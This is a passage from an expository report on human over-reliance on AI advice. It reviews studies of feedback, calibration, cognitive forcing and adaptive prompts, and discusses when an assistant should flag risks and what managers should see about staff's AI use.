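The officer in the earlier example accepted 16 of the AI's 20 corrections, which gave her a RAIR of 0.8. She kept only four of her ten right answers that the AI contradicted, which gave her an RSR of 0.4. She finished with 80 right answers out of 100. The table shows three messages the bank could send her, with an invented average for her colleagues.

| Message | What she might do next | Right answers out of 100 |
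|---|---|---|
| "Your self-reliance score is 0.4 out of 1. You rely on the AI too much." | Switch to the AI's answer half as often, in no particular cases | 75 |
| "You accept 80% of the AI's corrections. Your colleagues average 65%." | Decide that following the AI works, and always do it | 80 |
| "When you and the AI disagreed about salaried applicants, it was right 16 times out of 18. When you disagreed about self-employed applicants, you were right eight times out of 12. You gave up six right answers, five of them about self-employed applicants. Here are the files." | Follow the AI on salaried applicants and her own judgement on self-employed ones | 84 |

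If she made half as many switches after the first message, chosen at random, she would lose eight corrections and keep three more of her own right answers. Her RSR would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 even though her results got worse. A bank that checked only RSR, the score it had told her to improve, would think the feedback had worked.

The second message praises something that may not deserve it, since anyone can get a perfect RAIR by always switching to the AI's answer. If she did that, she would still get 80 answers right, and the total wouldn't show that she had stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

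Only the third message shows her where to change, but eight right answers out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 90%. Before telling her to trust herself on self-employed applicants, the bank should check how the AI did on the bank's other old loans to self-employed people. Some of her six switches may also have been sensible decisions that turned out badly, so she would do better to look for what the files have in common than to treat each switch as a mistake.

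### Learning how often the AI is right

People can quickly adjust how much they rely on an AI if they find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the chatbot 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong.

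When people weren't shown the correct answers, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. People evidently didn't learn how good the chatbot was by talking to it. Their reliance tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

That lesson was easy to learn because a few answers are enough to show that a chatbot is always wrong. In the first experiment, the difference between a chatbot that had always been right and one that had been right half the time was already less clear. Real systems differ by much less. A person would need to see about 430 answers from each of two AIs to tell which is right 95% of the time and which 90%. So an organisation should add up the results from all its staff and give them the totals for each kind of task, instead of expecting people to learn from experience how often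 an AI is right.

Overall figures alone may not change what people do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail. People's stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the AI. An organisation can tell which has happened by asking people, before and after the feedback, how often they think the AI is right on a given kind of case. If the officer still believes the AI is good at judging self-employed applicants, a running total of its results might persuade her otherwise. If she knows it isn't and follows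 it anyway, she needs help acting on that belief, such as a rule to reread the file before she switches.

### Showing people their own mistakes

Gaole He and colleagues tested feedback about the person instead of the AI. They suspected that people who overrate themselves reject good advice, and that showing them their mistakes would help. The 249 people in their analysis answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They answered six questions, then four, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six, and after each of those sets participants estimated how many they had got right.

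About half the participants received the four middle questions as a tutorial. They saw the correct answer to each, and anyone who had answered wrong also read why that answer was wrong. The others did the same four questions without learning the answers. Half of each group also saw which parts of the text had most influenced the AI, but this made no significant difference.

On the first six questions, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. They also got fewer questions right (45% against 61%), which He and colleagues attribute to under-reliance. But some of the accuracy gap is arithmetic, because people who do badly have more possible scores above their own and so are more likely to guess too high.

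The main results concern the 87 people who had the tutorial and had misjudged their first score. The average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. How their answers changed depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their first score.

| | Underrated themselves (37 people), before | After | Overrated themselves (50 people), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
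| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RAIR | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

All three falls were statistically significant. None of the rises met the study's threshold, which He and colleagues made stricter because they tested several hypotheses.

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made modest people overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. This is plausible, especially since the AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only a third of the others. If so, the feedback harmed the people who had been doing best.

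However, regression to the mean could also explain this result. The researchers grouped people by their scores on the first six questions, and a score on so few questions depends a lot on luck. People who happened to do well were more likely to be classed as having underrated themselves, and their scores would tend to fall on later questions as their luck ran out.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose everyone has a 55% chance of getting any question right and always guesses that they got three out of six. Those who get four or more right count as having underrated themselves, and they average 74%. On the next six questions they average 55%, although nothing about them has changed. He and colleagues observed almost exactly the same fall, from 0.73 to 0.55.

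The improvement in self-assessment could have the same cause, because the 87 people did not include anyone whose first estimate was exactly right. In the example, leaving those people out makes the average error fall from 1.39 questions to 0.97 without any tutorial, a drop of 30% compared with the real drop of 32%. The example is a worse fit for the people who overrated themselves, since it predicts a rise from 28% to 55%, much larger than the real one. It is also simplified, because real people differ in ability and don't all make the same guess. But it shows that the results could look much as they do even if the tutorial had no effect.

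The untutored participants' results could settle whether the tutorial did harm, since luck would have affected both groups in the same way. He and colleagues compare the two groups only as a whole, and found that the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.122) or on any measure of reliance in the last six questions. They don't report how untutored participants who had underrated themselves did. If those participants' accuracy also fell to about 55%, the tutorial did no harm. The data are public, so someone could check.

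He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overrated themselves. This is weak support for the tutorial because they calculated self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from that person's estimate of it. If someone's score rose while their estimate stayed the same, their self-assessment would automatically seem to improve.

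So the experiment doesn't establish that showing people their mistakes helps those who overrate themselves or harms those who don't. He and colleagues advise showing people the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the AI and themselves, and that still seems right. For the loan officer, the feedback would include the four cases where she rightly overruled the AI. It also makes sense to choose a set of examples in which the AI is wrong about as often as in real work, or to tell people that the examples aren't representative.

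### Matching confidence to accuracy

A total score doesn't help the officer decide about one application. She has to go by how confident she is in her own answer, and people do seem to use their confidence this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's conflicting one. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. Relying on confidence helps only if people are more confident when they are right. In the same study, explanations from the AI raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

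Calibration means that a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Researchers often measure how far someone falls short by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence:

calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of answers in the group × |share right − average confidence|).

Suppose the officer says she is 90% sure of 40 of her first answers and gets 30 right, and 60% sure of the other 60 and gets 40 right. She is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, so her average confidence (72%) is still close to her accuracy (70%). Her calibration error, which includes both gaps, is 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.6 × |0.67 − 0.60| = 0.10.

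But confidence can have a calibration error of zero and still not be useful. If she said she was 70% sure of every application, her error would be zero, but she couldn't use her confidence to decide which answers to keep when the AI disagreed.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways of improving calibration. They had 241 people judge, without an AI, whether someone described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to consider why an answer might be wrong before stating their confidence, and another could bet coins on each answer. A third group first did 20 extra cases. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The rest did none of these.

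All three methods made people more accurate than those without help, but calibration improved only in the group that considered the opposite and the group that got feedback. Considering the opposite was also harder work. People without help rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups did, so asking people whether they know their limits is not a good test.

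Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback with 117 people who received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases and showed its confidence. People who had received the feedback were less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but just as likely when it was wrong. They were also more likely to go with the more confident judgment, whether their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but increased them when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore advise checking the AI's calibration before trying to improve people's.

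It isn't clear that better calibration caused the improvement. The feedback group had practised on 20 cases with the right answers, while the others had done only a few demonstration cases. The feedback group was also more accurate before seeing the AI's advice, and people who start with more right answers will end up wrong less often when the AI agrees with them. When people disagreed with the AI and had to choose between its answer and their own, the feedback made no significant difference to accuracy. The feedback may mostly have taught people to guess incomes better. That would still be useful, but ordinary practice with answers might do it just as well.

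### Dashboards for learners

Students who write with an AI can get feedback on how they use it as well as on what they hand in. In *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, Chen (2025) built a dashboard for university students writing the abstract of a research paper with a chatbot. It showed their progress and compared the finished abstract's scores with the targets they had set. A language model also rated their five most recent prompts on four qualities, including independent thinking, which meant asking the chatbot for guidance instead of asking it to write the text.

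All 39 students had the dashboard, but only 22 could see the reasons for their scores and ask questions about them. These students averaged 90.0% on a test of what makes a good abstract, compared with 81.8% for the other 17. Their own abstracts averaged 15.7 out of 21, compared with 14.9 for the others, which wasn't a significant difference. This is some evidence that students learn more from scores with reasons than from scores alone. It doesn't show that having a dashboard is better than having none, because every student had one. It also doesn't show that students became more independent, because Chen doesn't compare their prompts over time or test whether they could write an abstract alone.

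The rating for independent thinking is also easy to get wrong, because it depends only on what the student types. A student who asks for a full draft to critique it would get a low rating, while one who asks for advice and copies it word for word would get a high one. If the rating counted towards a grade, students would soon learn to phrase their requests as questions. The rating is probably more useful for a student and teacher to discuss.

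*Designing Against Deskilling* remains the better evidence on skill, because it followed this kind of feedback with an unaided test.

### What other research on feedback suggests

Feedback on AI use is new, but researchers have studied feedback on other kinds of work for about a century. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 results. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person above about 66% of people who got no feedback. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, which chance alone doesn't explain.

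In a later article, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that feedback about failure and feedback about success differ in their average effect. They suggest that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. If so, the bank should give the officer feedback about self-employed applicants rather than tell her that she is an over-reliant person. The theory was preliminary and relied on comparisons between different studies, but following it has no downside.

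Medicine provides more recent evidence. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised trials, up to June 2020, in which researchers measured health professionals' work against a standard and told them the result. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points. Most trials combined feedback with something else, such as training or reminders, so these modest gains may not come from feedback alone.

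Feedback tended to work better when

- it covered the individual's own work instead of the team's
- it compared them with top performers or a benchmark
- it involved a respected colleague they already knew
- it allowed some discussion
- it came with a specific plan for improvement.

People who had been doing badly also improved more. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no significant difference. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. However, trials that tested features of feedback directly did support comparing people with their peers and helping them focus on the most important problems.

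The advice about top performers is hard to follow using reliance scores, because a high RAIR or RSR alone may not reflect good judgement. If the bank wants to compare its officers, it should look at how often each is right on similar applications, and then describe what the best ones do. The bank would also need far more cases than most officers have.

Unexpectedly, feedback that people received repeatedly was associated with smaller effects than feedback they received once. This doesn't prove that repetition does harm, because organisers may have repeated feedback where the problem was hardest to fix. But there seems to be no good reason to send everyone a reliance score each week. Sending it twice a year may be plenty, provided enough cases have built up to show a pattern.

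### Testing a feedback scheme

Feedback can do harm, so an organisation should test a scheme before making it permanent. It should randomly choose who gets the feedback. If colleagues would discuss their results, it is better to choose whole teams at random, though this requires more people.

Everyone should do the same practice cases and tests, so that the groups differ only in the feedback they get. Three groups would be better still: one that only does the cases, one that also sees the right answers, and one that gets both the answers and feedback on its reliance. The second group would show what practice with answers achieves by itself, which Ma and colleagues' experiment could not. If the organisation wants to know whether feedback affects modest and overconfident people differently, it should decide how to sort them before seeing the results, and compare each type with people of the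 same type who got no feedback.

The number of people depends on how large an effect the organisation wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

independent tests. If people now catch 60% of planted errors and the organisation hopes for 70%, then n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 per group.

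Several tests of the same person aren't independent, because some people tend to catch more errors than others. If each person takes m tests and the correlation between one person's results is r, the number of tests has to be 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. With ten tests each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs 353 × 1.9 ÷ 10, or about 68 people.

| Planted errors per person | People needed in each group (correlation 0.1) |
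|---|---|
| 1 | 353 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 50 | 42 |

Beyond about 20 tests per person, adding tests only slightly reduces the number of people needed. That number also depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess until someone measures it. If the correlation were 0.3, a study with ten tests per person would need 131 people per group.

A rise of ten points would also be a good result by the standards of medicine. To detect a rise from 60% to 66%, close to the average gain in the Cochrane review, the organisation would need about 193 people per group, each taking ten tests. An office with 20 analysts, ten in each group, could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 84% or more. Most offices would therefore have to join a larger trial that uses the same messages and tests at every site.

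The trial should record how often people reject right answers or flag correct items, as well as how many planted errors they catch, because people can catch more errors by distrusting everything. Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and feedback leads people to correct 70% of its mistakes instead of 60%, but also to reject 8% of its right answers instead of 5%. They fix one more mistake but spoil 2.7 more right answers, so the work gets worse even though they correct a larger share of the mistakes.

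It should also record how long the work takes. Catching one more error in ten might be worth an extra five minutes on a drug dose but not on an internal memo. People who find the checks tedious may also stop using the AI, even where it helps.

The last thing to measure is how well people work without the AI, before the feedback and some months after it. Feedback might lead an analyst to write more of each report herself and so keep her skill, or it might make her better at spotting the AI's usual mistakes while her own writing continues to decline. Her score on planted errors could rise by the same amount in both cases.

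## Prompting people during the work

Unlike feedback after the work, prompts during it can stop a mistake before it goes out. Software can step in while the loan officer is deciding or the analyst is reading the AI's draft. It can make them answer before seeing the AI's answer, question them about the draft, hold back advice, or show them how much of the AI's text they have reused. The assistant can also point out a risk they seem to have missed. Some of these methods reduced over-reliance in experiments, but they take time, and some probably make people reject more good advice.

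### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a step in the interface that makes people think before they accept the AI's output. One example is asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which researchers also do to measure reliance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in the much-cited *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and reasons appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table combines the forcing designs because their results were similar.

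| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion about what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI in the first choice, which was what to remove. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. For the full swap, they followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

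Forcing also didn't improve results over all the meals. Since the overall averages were about equal, people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, removing the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those meals instead of 72%. This is an inference from rounded averages, and the gap may be due to chance. It would matter more with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of meals and both effects stayed the same, forcing would prevent about one wrong answer in 100 and cause nearly five.

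A 30-second wait per decision also adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and the wait reduces the share of wrong suggestions that people follow from 64% to 48%, they follow four fewer wrong suggestions, or one fewer for every 12.5 minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, avoiding one takes about an hour of waiting. That much time might be justified for decisions about drug doses, but hardly for decisions about lunch.

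People rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The half of participants with a higher need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys hard thinking, gained more from forcing on the whole swap, but they were also the ones who liked it less than the ordinary designs. The other half gained almost as much on the first choice (17 points against 21), so the benefit was not limited to people who enjoy hard thinking.

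Staff who can choose their own interface may therefore choose the one that protects them least from over-reliance. It is probably better for a company to use forcing only for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences and the AI is often wrong, and to tell staff why it is used.

### Asking questions about the AI's work

A delay gives people time to think but doesn't direct their attention to anything specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried more specific prompts with 214 people who reviewed AI drafts, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a mistake, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

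One group had to pick a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who got the what-if question accepted it most often. The reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. So the experiment is evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than the what-if question, but only weak evidence that either works better than no prompt.

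An appendix reports the reverse of the main finding. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives accuracies of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for no prompt and 58% for the what-if group. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The appendix also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so it may have counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, the adjusted figures would favour the assumptions prompt, but someone needs to check the data before relying on this explanation.

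People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts led some to read parts of the plan they had skipped or go back to the source material. One person said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

In another experiment, the AI asked the questions. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw it again with one of six aids. Before any aid appeared, people gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had reached alone on questions the AI got wrong.

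Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), but questions from the AI (p = 0.302) and stating one's own confidence (p = 0.674) did not. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The questions also came after people had seen the AI's answer, when they may already have made up their minds. The paper contradicts itself about whether text or visual explanations helped, so it can't be used to choose between them.

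The most promising question to ask the analyst is about something specific that she can look up. "What does this plan assume about where the staffing figures come from?" prompts her to check the hospital data, whereas she can answer "Have you thought critically about this draft?" by just clicking yes.

### Adjusting help to the person

Fixed prompts interrupt careful and careless people alike. An adaptive system tries to intervene only when it is likely to help.

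In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) based the prompts on how much people trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. After every case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Trust strongly affected what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

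So the researchers had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a small language model, this improved results on the science questions at both extremes:

| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
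| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These figures cover cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. A ten-second pause before the final answer also helped when trust was high, but showing a message that the AI was thinking when trust was low did not help.

Giving reasons for doubt every time worked less well than giving them only when trust was high. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse when they always got reasons for doubt than when they got none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people look less closely at such reasons when they always appear. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence of habituation, in which people stop noticing a prompt because they have seen it so often.

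One weakness of the comparison is that the extra reasons could also change how much people trusted the AI later, so the cases that counted as "high trust" may have differed between the groups. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust isn't a fault if the AI is much better than the person. A doctor who trusts an excellent AI could become less accurate if the software keeps giving her reasons to doubt it.

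A bigger practical problem is knowing how much someone trusts the AI. Few people at work would rate their trust after every case, and they often don't learn the right answer straight away. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of these moments that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A method that misses half the moments and is wrong in half its alarms scores 0.5.

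Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had software learn what help to give. People chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and limits. The researchers first gave 142 people a random mixture of four kinds of help: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation available on request, or nothing. An algorithm then worked out which kind had the best results in which circumstances, where

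result = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy on a later test without AI.

λ sets how much the software prioritizes learning over the current decision, from 0 (only the decision) to 1 (only learning). The researchers made separate versions for people who enjoy hard thinking and people who enjoy it less.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the results. In both, the version aimed at accuracy beat the usual practice of always giving a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking got 75% right with it, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, the half of participants who enjoy thinking less got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

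The software achieved this largely by withholding the AI's advice when that advice was wrong. A real system doesn't know when the AI is wrong and has to go by the AI's confidence, so it will still pass on confident mistakes, which may be the most misleading ones.

Improving learning was harder. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking less than others do learned more from the version meant to improve learning than from the one meant to improve accuracy, but no more than from the usual recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, the version meant to improve learning had no clear advantage for anyone. Harvard's engineering school presents the work as a possible answer to both over-reliance and lost expertise, but the evidence that it helps with lost expertise is thin.

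The second experiment also shows that learning and over-reliance can rise together. Among people who get less enjoyment from thinking, those who got explanations without recommendations learned more than those who got both, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. That trade-off might be acceptable in a teaching exercise but not with real patients, which is another reason to let trainees practise on old cases.

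When people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, those who enjoy thinking did so 52% of the time and the others 21%. Similarly, the people who most need an optional "check this answer" button may be the least likely to press it.

Body signals could also guide when to prompt people. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when 32 people needed help with knowledge questions. Help at the predicted moments raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. However, the system was built to offer more help, so the study doesn't show that the same signals can reveal over-reliance. The method would also be hard to use at work because few employees would want to wear a skin sensor.

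### Showing writers how much they have reused

A writer may not notice how closely her text follows the AI's. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows this as she works. She pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and bars beside her draft show how similar the two are in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment.

Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One noticed a bar jump after pasting a passage and found that helpful. Another tried to make the bars go down. A third looked at them and concluded, "I could rely more on it", and the fourth felt reassured because the similarity in structure was lower than expected.

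The display evidently made people notice their reuse, but without a comparison group, it is unclear whether it changed how much they reused or improved their writing. It could also encourage students to replace the AI's words with synonyms, which would lower the display's bar for wording while keeping every idea. The student who thought of relying more on the AI may have been right to do so, or may have mistaken a low reading on the display for permission.

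The bars would be easier to interpret next to a baseline, because people in Welzel and Vincent's main experiment who had never seen an AI's answer still scored high for similarity in meaning to it. It would probably be more useful to highlight each passage that closely follows the AI's text and ask the writer whether she has checked it and agrees with it, so that she has something to do other than try to change the bars.

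### When the assistant should speak up

An assistant sometimes has information that a fixed prompt lacks. The user may have said that she has an exam on Friday, or that the report goes to a client in an hour. The assistant may also have a record of which sources it failed to open. It can use this information to point out a specific risk while she can still act on it.

An AI that prompts people about their reliance on it needs a standard for when to do so, as does anyone else who judges reliance. The signs below justify a remark only when they conflict with the person's own goal, or when a likely mistake would do much more harm than the effort of checking.

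| What happens | Speak up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student preparing for an exam without AI asks for one full solution after another | Yes | It conflicts with her stated goal |
| Someone approves a long plan to change live data three seconds after it appears | Yes | She can't have read it, and the harm may be permanent |
| An analyst is about to send a report with sources that the assistant couldn't open | Yes | There is a specific risk that she may not know about |
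| A manager's question shows that she has misunderstood a report she is about to sign | Yes | She will have to answer for it |
| Someone asks for a whole program or pastes a whole page | No | That may be exactly what she needs |
| Someone never questions an answer | No | The answers may be right, or she may check them elsewhere |
| Someone uses the assistant all day | No | Frequent use doesn't show that she uses it badly |
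| Someone quickly approves small changes that are easy to undo | No | Reading each one may cost more than the mistakes |

Several weak signs of over-reliance don't necessarily add up to strong evidence of it. A person who uses the assistant all day, pastes its text and never argues with it may simply be doing routine work with a reliable tool.

The remark should describe the work rather than the person, since feedback seems to work less well when it draws attention to the self. It should state the risk, offer a quick way to deal with it, and leave the decision to the user when she bears the consequences. An organisation should test the suggested wordings below before adopting them.

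An AI could say to a learner, "You said you'll have to solve these without me on Friday. Do you want to try the first step of the next one and have me check it? I can also show you the full solution."

This gives her a reason she supplied herself. If she agrees, the assistant should give hints and wait for her attempts instead of asking permission again at every step. She could also choose this way of working at the start, before she is tired or stuck. The guided version of the GPT-4 tutor is a good reason to offer this option, because it largely avoided the harm to students' later exam results.

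For a hurried professional, the AI could say, "The report is ready. I couldn't open sources 12 and 31, and the main recommendation depends on 31. Checking it should take about two minutes. If you don't have time, I can take out the claim."

A general warning that AI makes mistakes would leave her with forty references to check and no idea where to start. With this wording, she has one reference to check and a safe alternative if she can't.

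If someone is about to approve a consequential action without reading it, the AI could say, "This will delete 12,000 customer records from the live system. The plan depends on last night's backup working, but nobody has tested it. I can test it now, which takes ten minutes. To go ahead without the test, type the number of records to be deleted."

Typing the number is a small form of cognitive forcing, and it is harder to do by habit than clicking "yes". It doesn't prove she understands the plan, so an organisation may also want to require a tested backup or a second person's approval.

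### The case against speaking up

The assistant sees only part of the work. The analyst may have checked source 31 in the library that morning, and the engineer may have read the plan in another window before she approved it. If so, an assistant that told either of them she was relying on it too much would be wrong, and she would know it. The wordings above would still be accurate, because they describe what the assistant couldn't open or what nobody recorded testing. "If you've already checked it, go ahead" takes up a few seconds of the analyst's time. The software should still wait for the confirmation before deleting live data.

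The assistant may also misjudge what it sees. If it recognised over-reliance only about as well as Srinivasan and Thomason's methods recognised high trust, half of its remarks might go to people who didn't need them. This is a strong reason not to let it guess at someone's trust, effort or motives, but a weaker reason to stop it remarking on a deletion or an unopened source, because those remarks depend much less on inferring what the person is thinking.

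This answer doesn't cover mistakes the assistant has missed. The assistant can't warn about a source it has confidently misread, and an analyst who gets warnings about two sources may assume the other 38 are fine. The assistant should therefore also say what it hasn't checked, for example, "I opened the other 38, but I didn't compare their figures with your hospital data." It should direct people to check against something outside the conversation, because a mistaken assistant can talk them out of a well-founded doubt, as the deliberately misleading chatbot did.

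Prompting people about their reliance on AI can seem patronising. An adult who asks for a finished letter hasn't asked for a lesson in writing one, and a remark about her independence would be irritating even if it were right, so the assistant should write the letter. When it has a reason to speak, it should normally do so once, accept the answer and remember it for the rest of the task. It can raise the matter again if the stakes change, such as when a practice program is about to handle real payments.

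Respecting people's wishes also means telling them what the system is tracking. Software that estimates users' trust to protect them could use the same estimate to make them rely on it more. Srinivasan and Thomason warn about such manipulation and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. Users should also know whether anyone else will see the remarks, because they have a reason to hide their doubts from an assistant that reports to a supervisor.

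Even good prompts may stop working once people have seen them many times. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither could measure effects over months. An organisation can test this by turning the prompts off for a random share of suitable low-risk tasks and comparing how many planted errors people catch with and without them, in the first month and again six months later. If the difference has disappeared, the prompts are only taking up time, and the organisation should remove them or keep them for fewer, more serious cases.

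## Reporting reliance to supervisors

The analyst's manager could ask for anything from a yearly average for his department to every prompt the analyst has typed, but what he receives should depend on the decision he has to make. *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Human Resources Director*, reports similar advice from behavioural psychologists, who say employers should choose the outcome they care about before they combine chats, survey comments and other data on their staff.

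| Decision | What the manager needs to know | Level of detail | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training to offer | Which kinds of planted error people miss | Team totals | The manager and the team |
| How much work to assign | Whether people miss more when they have more to review | Team totals at different workloads | Whoever sets the workload |
| Whether to change the AI | Which of its mistakes get through | Totals for all users, with examples but no names | Whoever runs the system |
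| Whether someone can work unsupervised | What she can explain and do alone | Her own test results | The analyst and her manager |
| Whether to discipline someone | What happened in one incident, and which rule applied | The records of that incident | The analyst and an investigator other than her manager |

The supervisor doesn't need names for the first three decisions, and names could even mislead him. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention because an agent keeps asking for permission. If the whole team approves requests faster as they become more numerous, the number of requests is the likely cause. A report naming the fastest approver could lead him to blame her for how somebody set up the agent.

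Supervisors need to know who someone is to discipline them, but a reliance score is a poor basis for discipline because it doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. If the consultancy's written standard requires analysts to open every reference, and the analyst signed a statement that she had, the three fake references are good evidence against her. The log for that one report may be enough to decide the case, so the manager doesn't need to read her other conversations.

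Team results can still expose individuals if the team is small. Suppose five people catch 70% of planted errors on average. One of them leaves, and the average is recalculated from the same results without that person and rises to 80%. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the person who left caught 5 × 70 − 4 × 80 = 30%. A company should therefore set a minimum group size and avoid publishing results for groups that differ by only one or two people.

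### A dashboard that hides the conversations

Teachers face a similar choice about students' chats with AI. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, built MRDash, a system that summarises the chats so that teachers don't have to read them. A filter removes sensitive information before the system stores a conversation. After each session, a second AI sorts the student's prompts into planning (working out what the task requires), monitoring (finding out what went wrong) and optimisation (improving a solution). It then writes a short account of what the student wanted and where she got stuck, and lists possible risks, such as asking for direct answers. The teacher sees these results and some class totals, but not the chat.

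Six instructors and eight students tried the dashboard for about half an hour. It used data from 230 sessions by an earlier class of 22 students, whose names the researchers had replaced. On a scale of 1 to 5, the instructors gave the dashboard an average of 4.67 for saving time and 4.00 for trustworthiness. The students rated their comfort with what it shared at 4.25.

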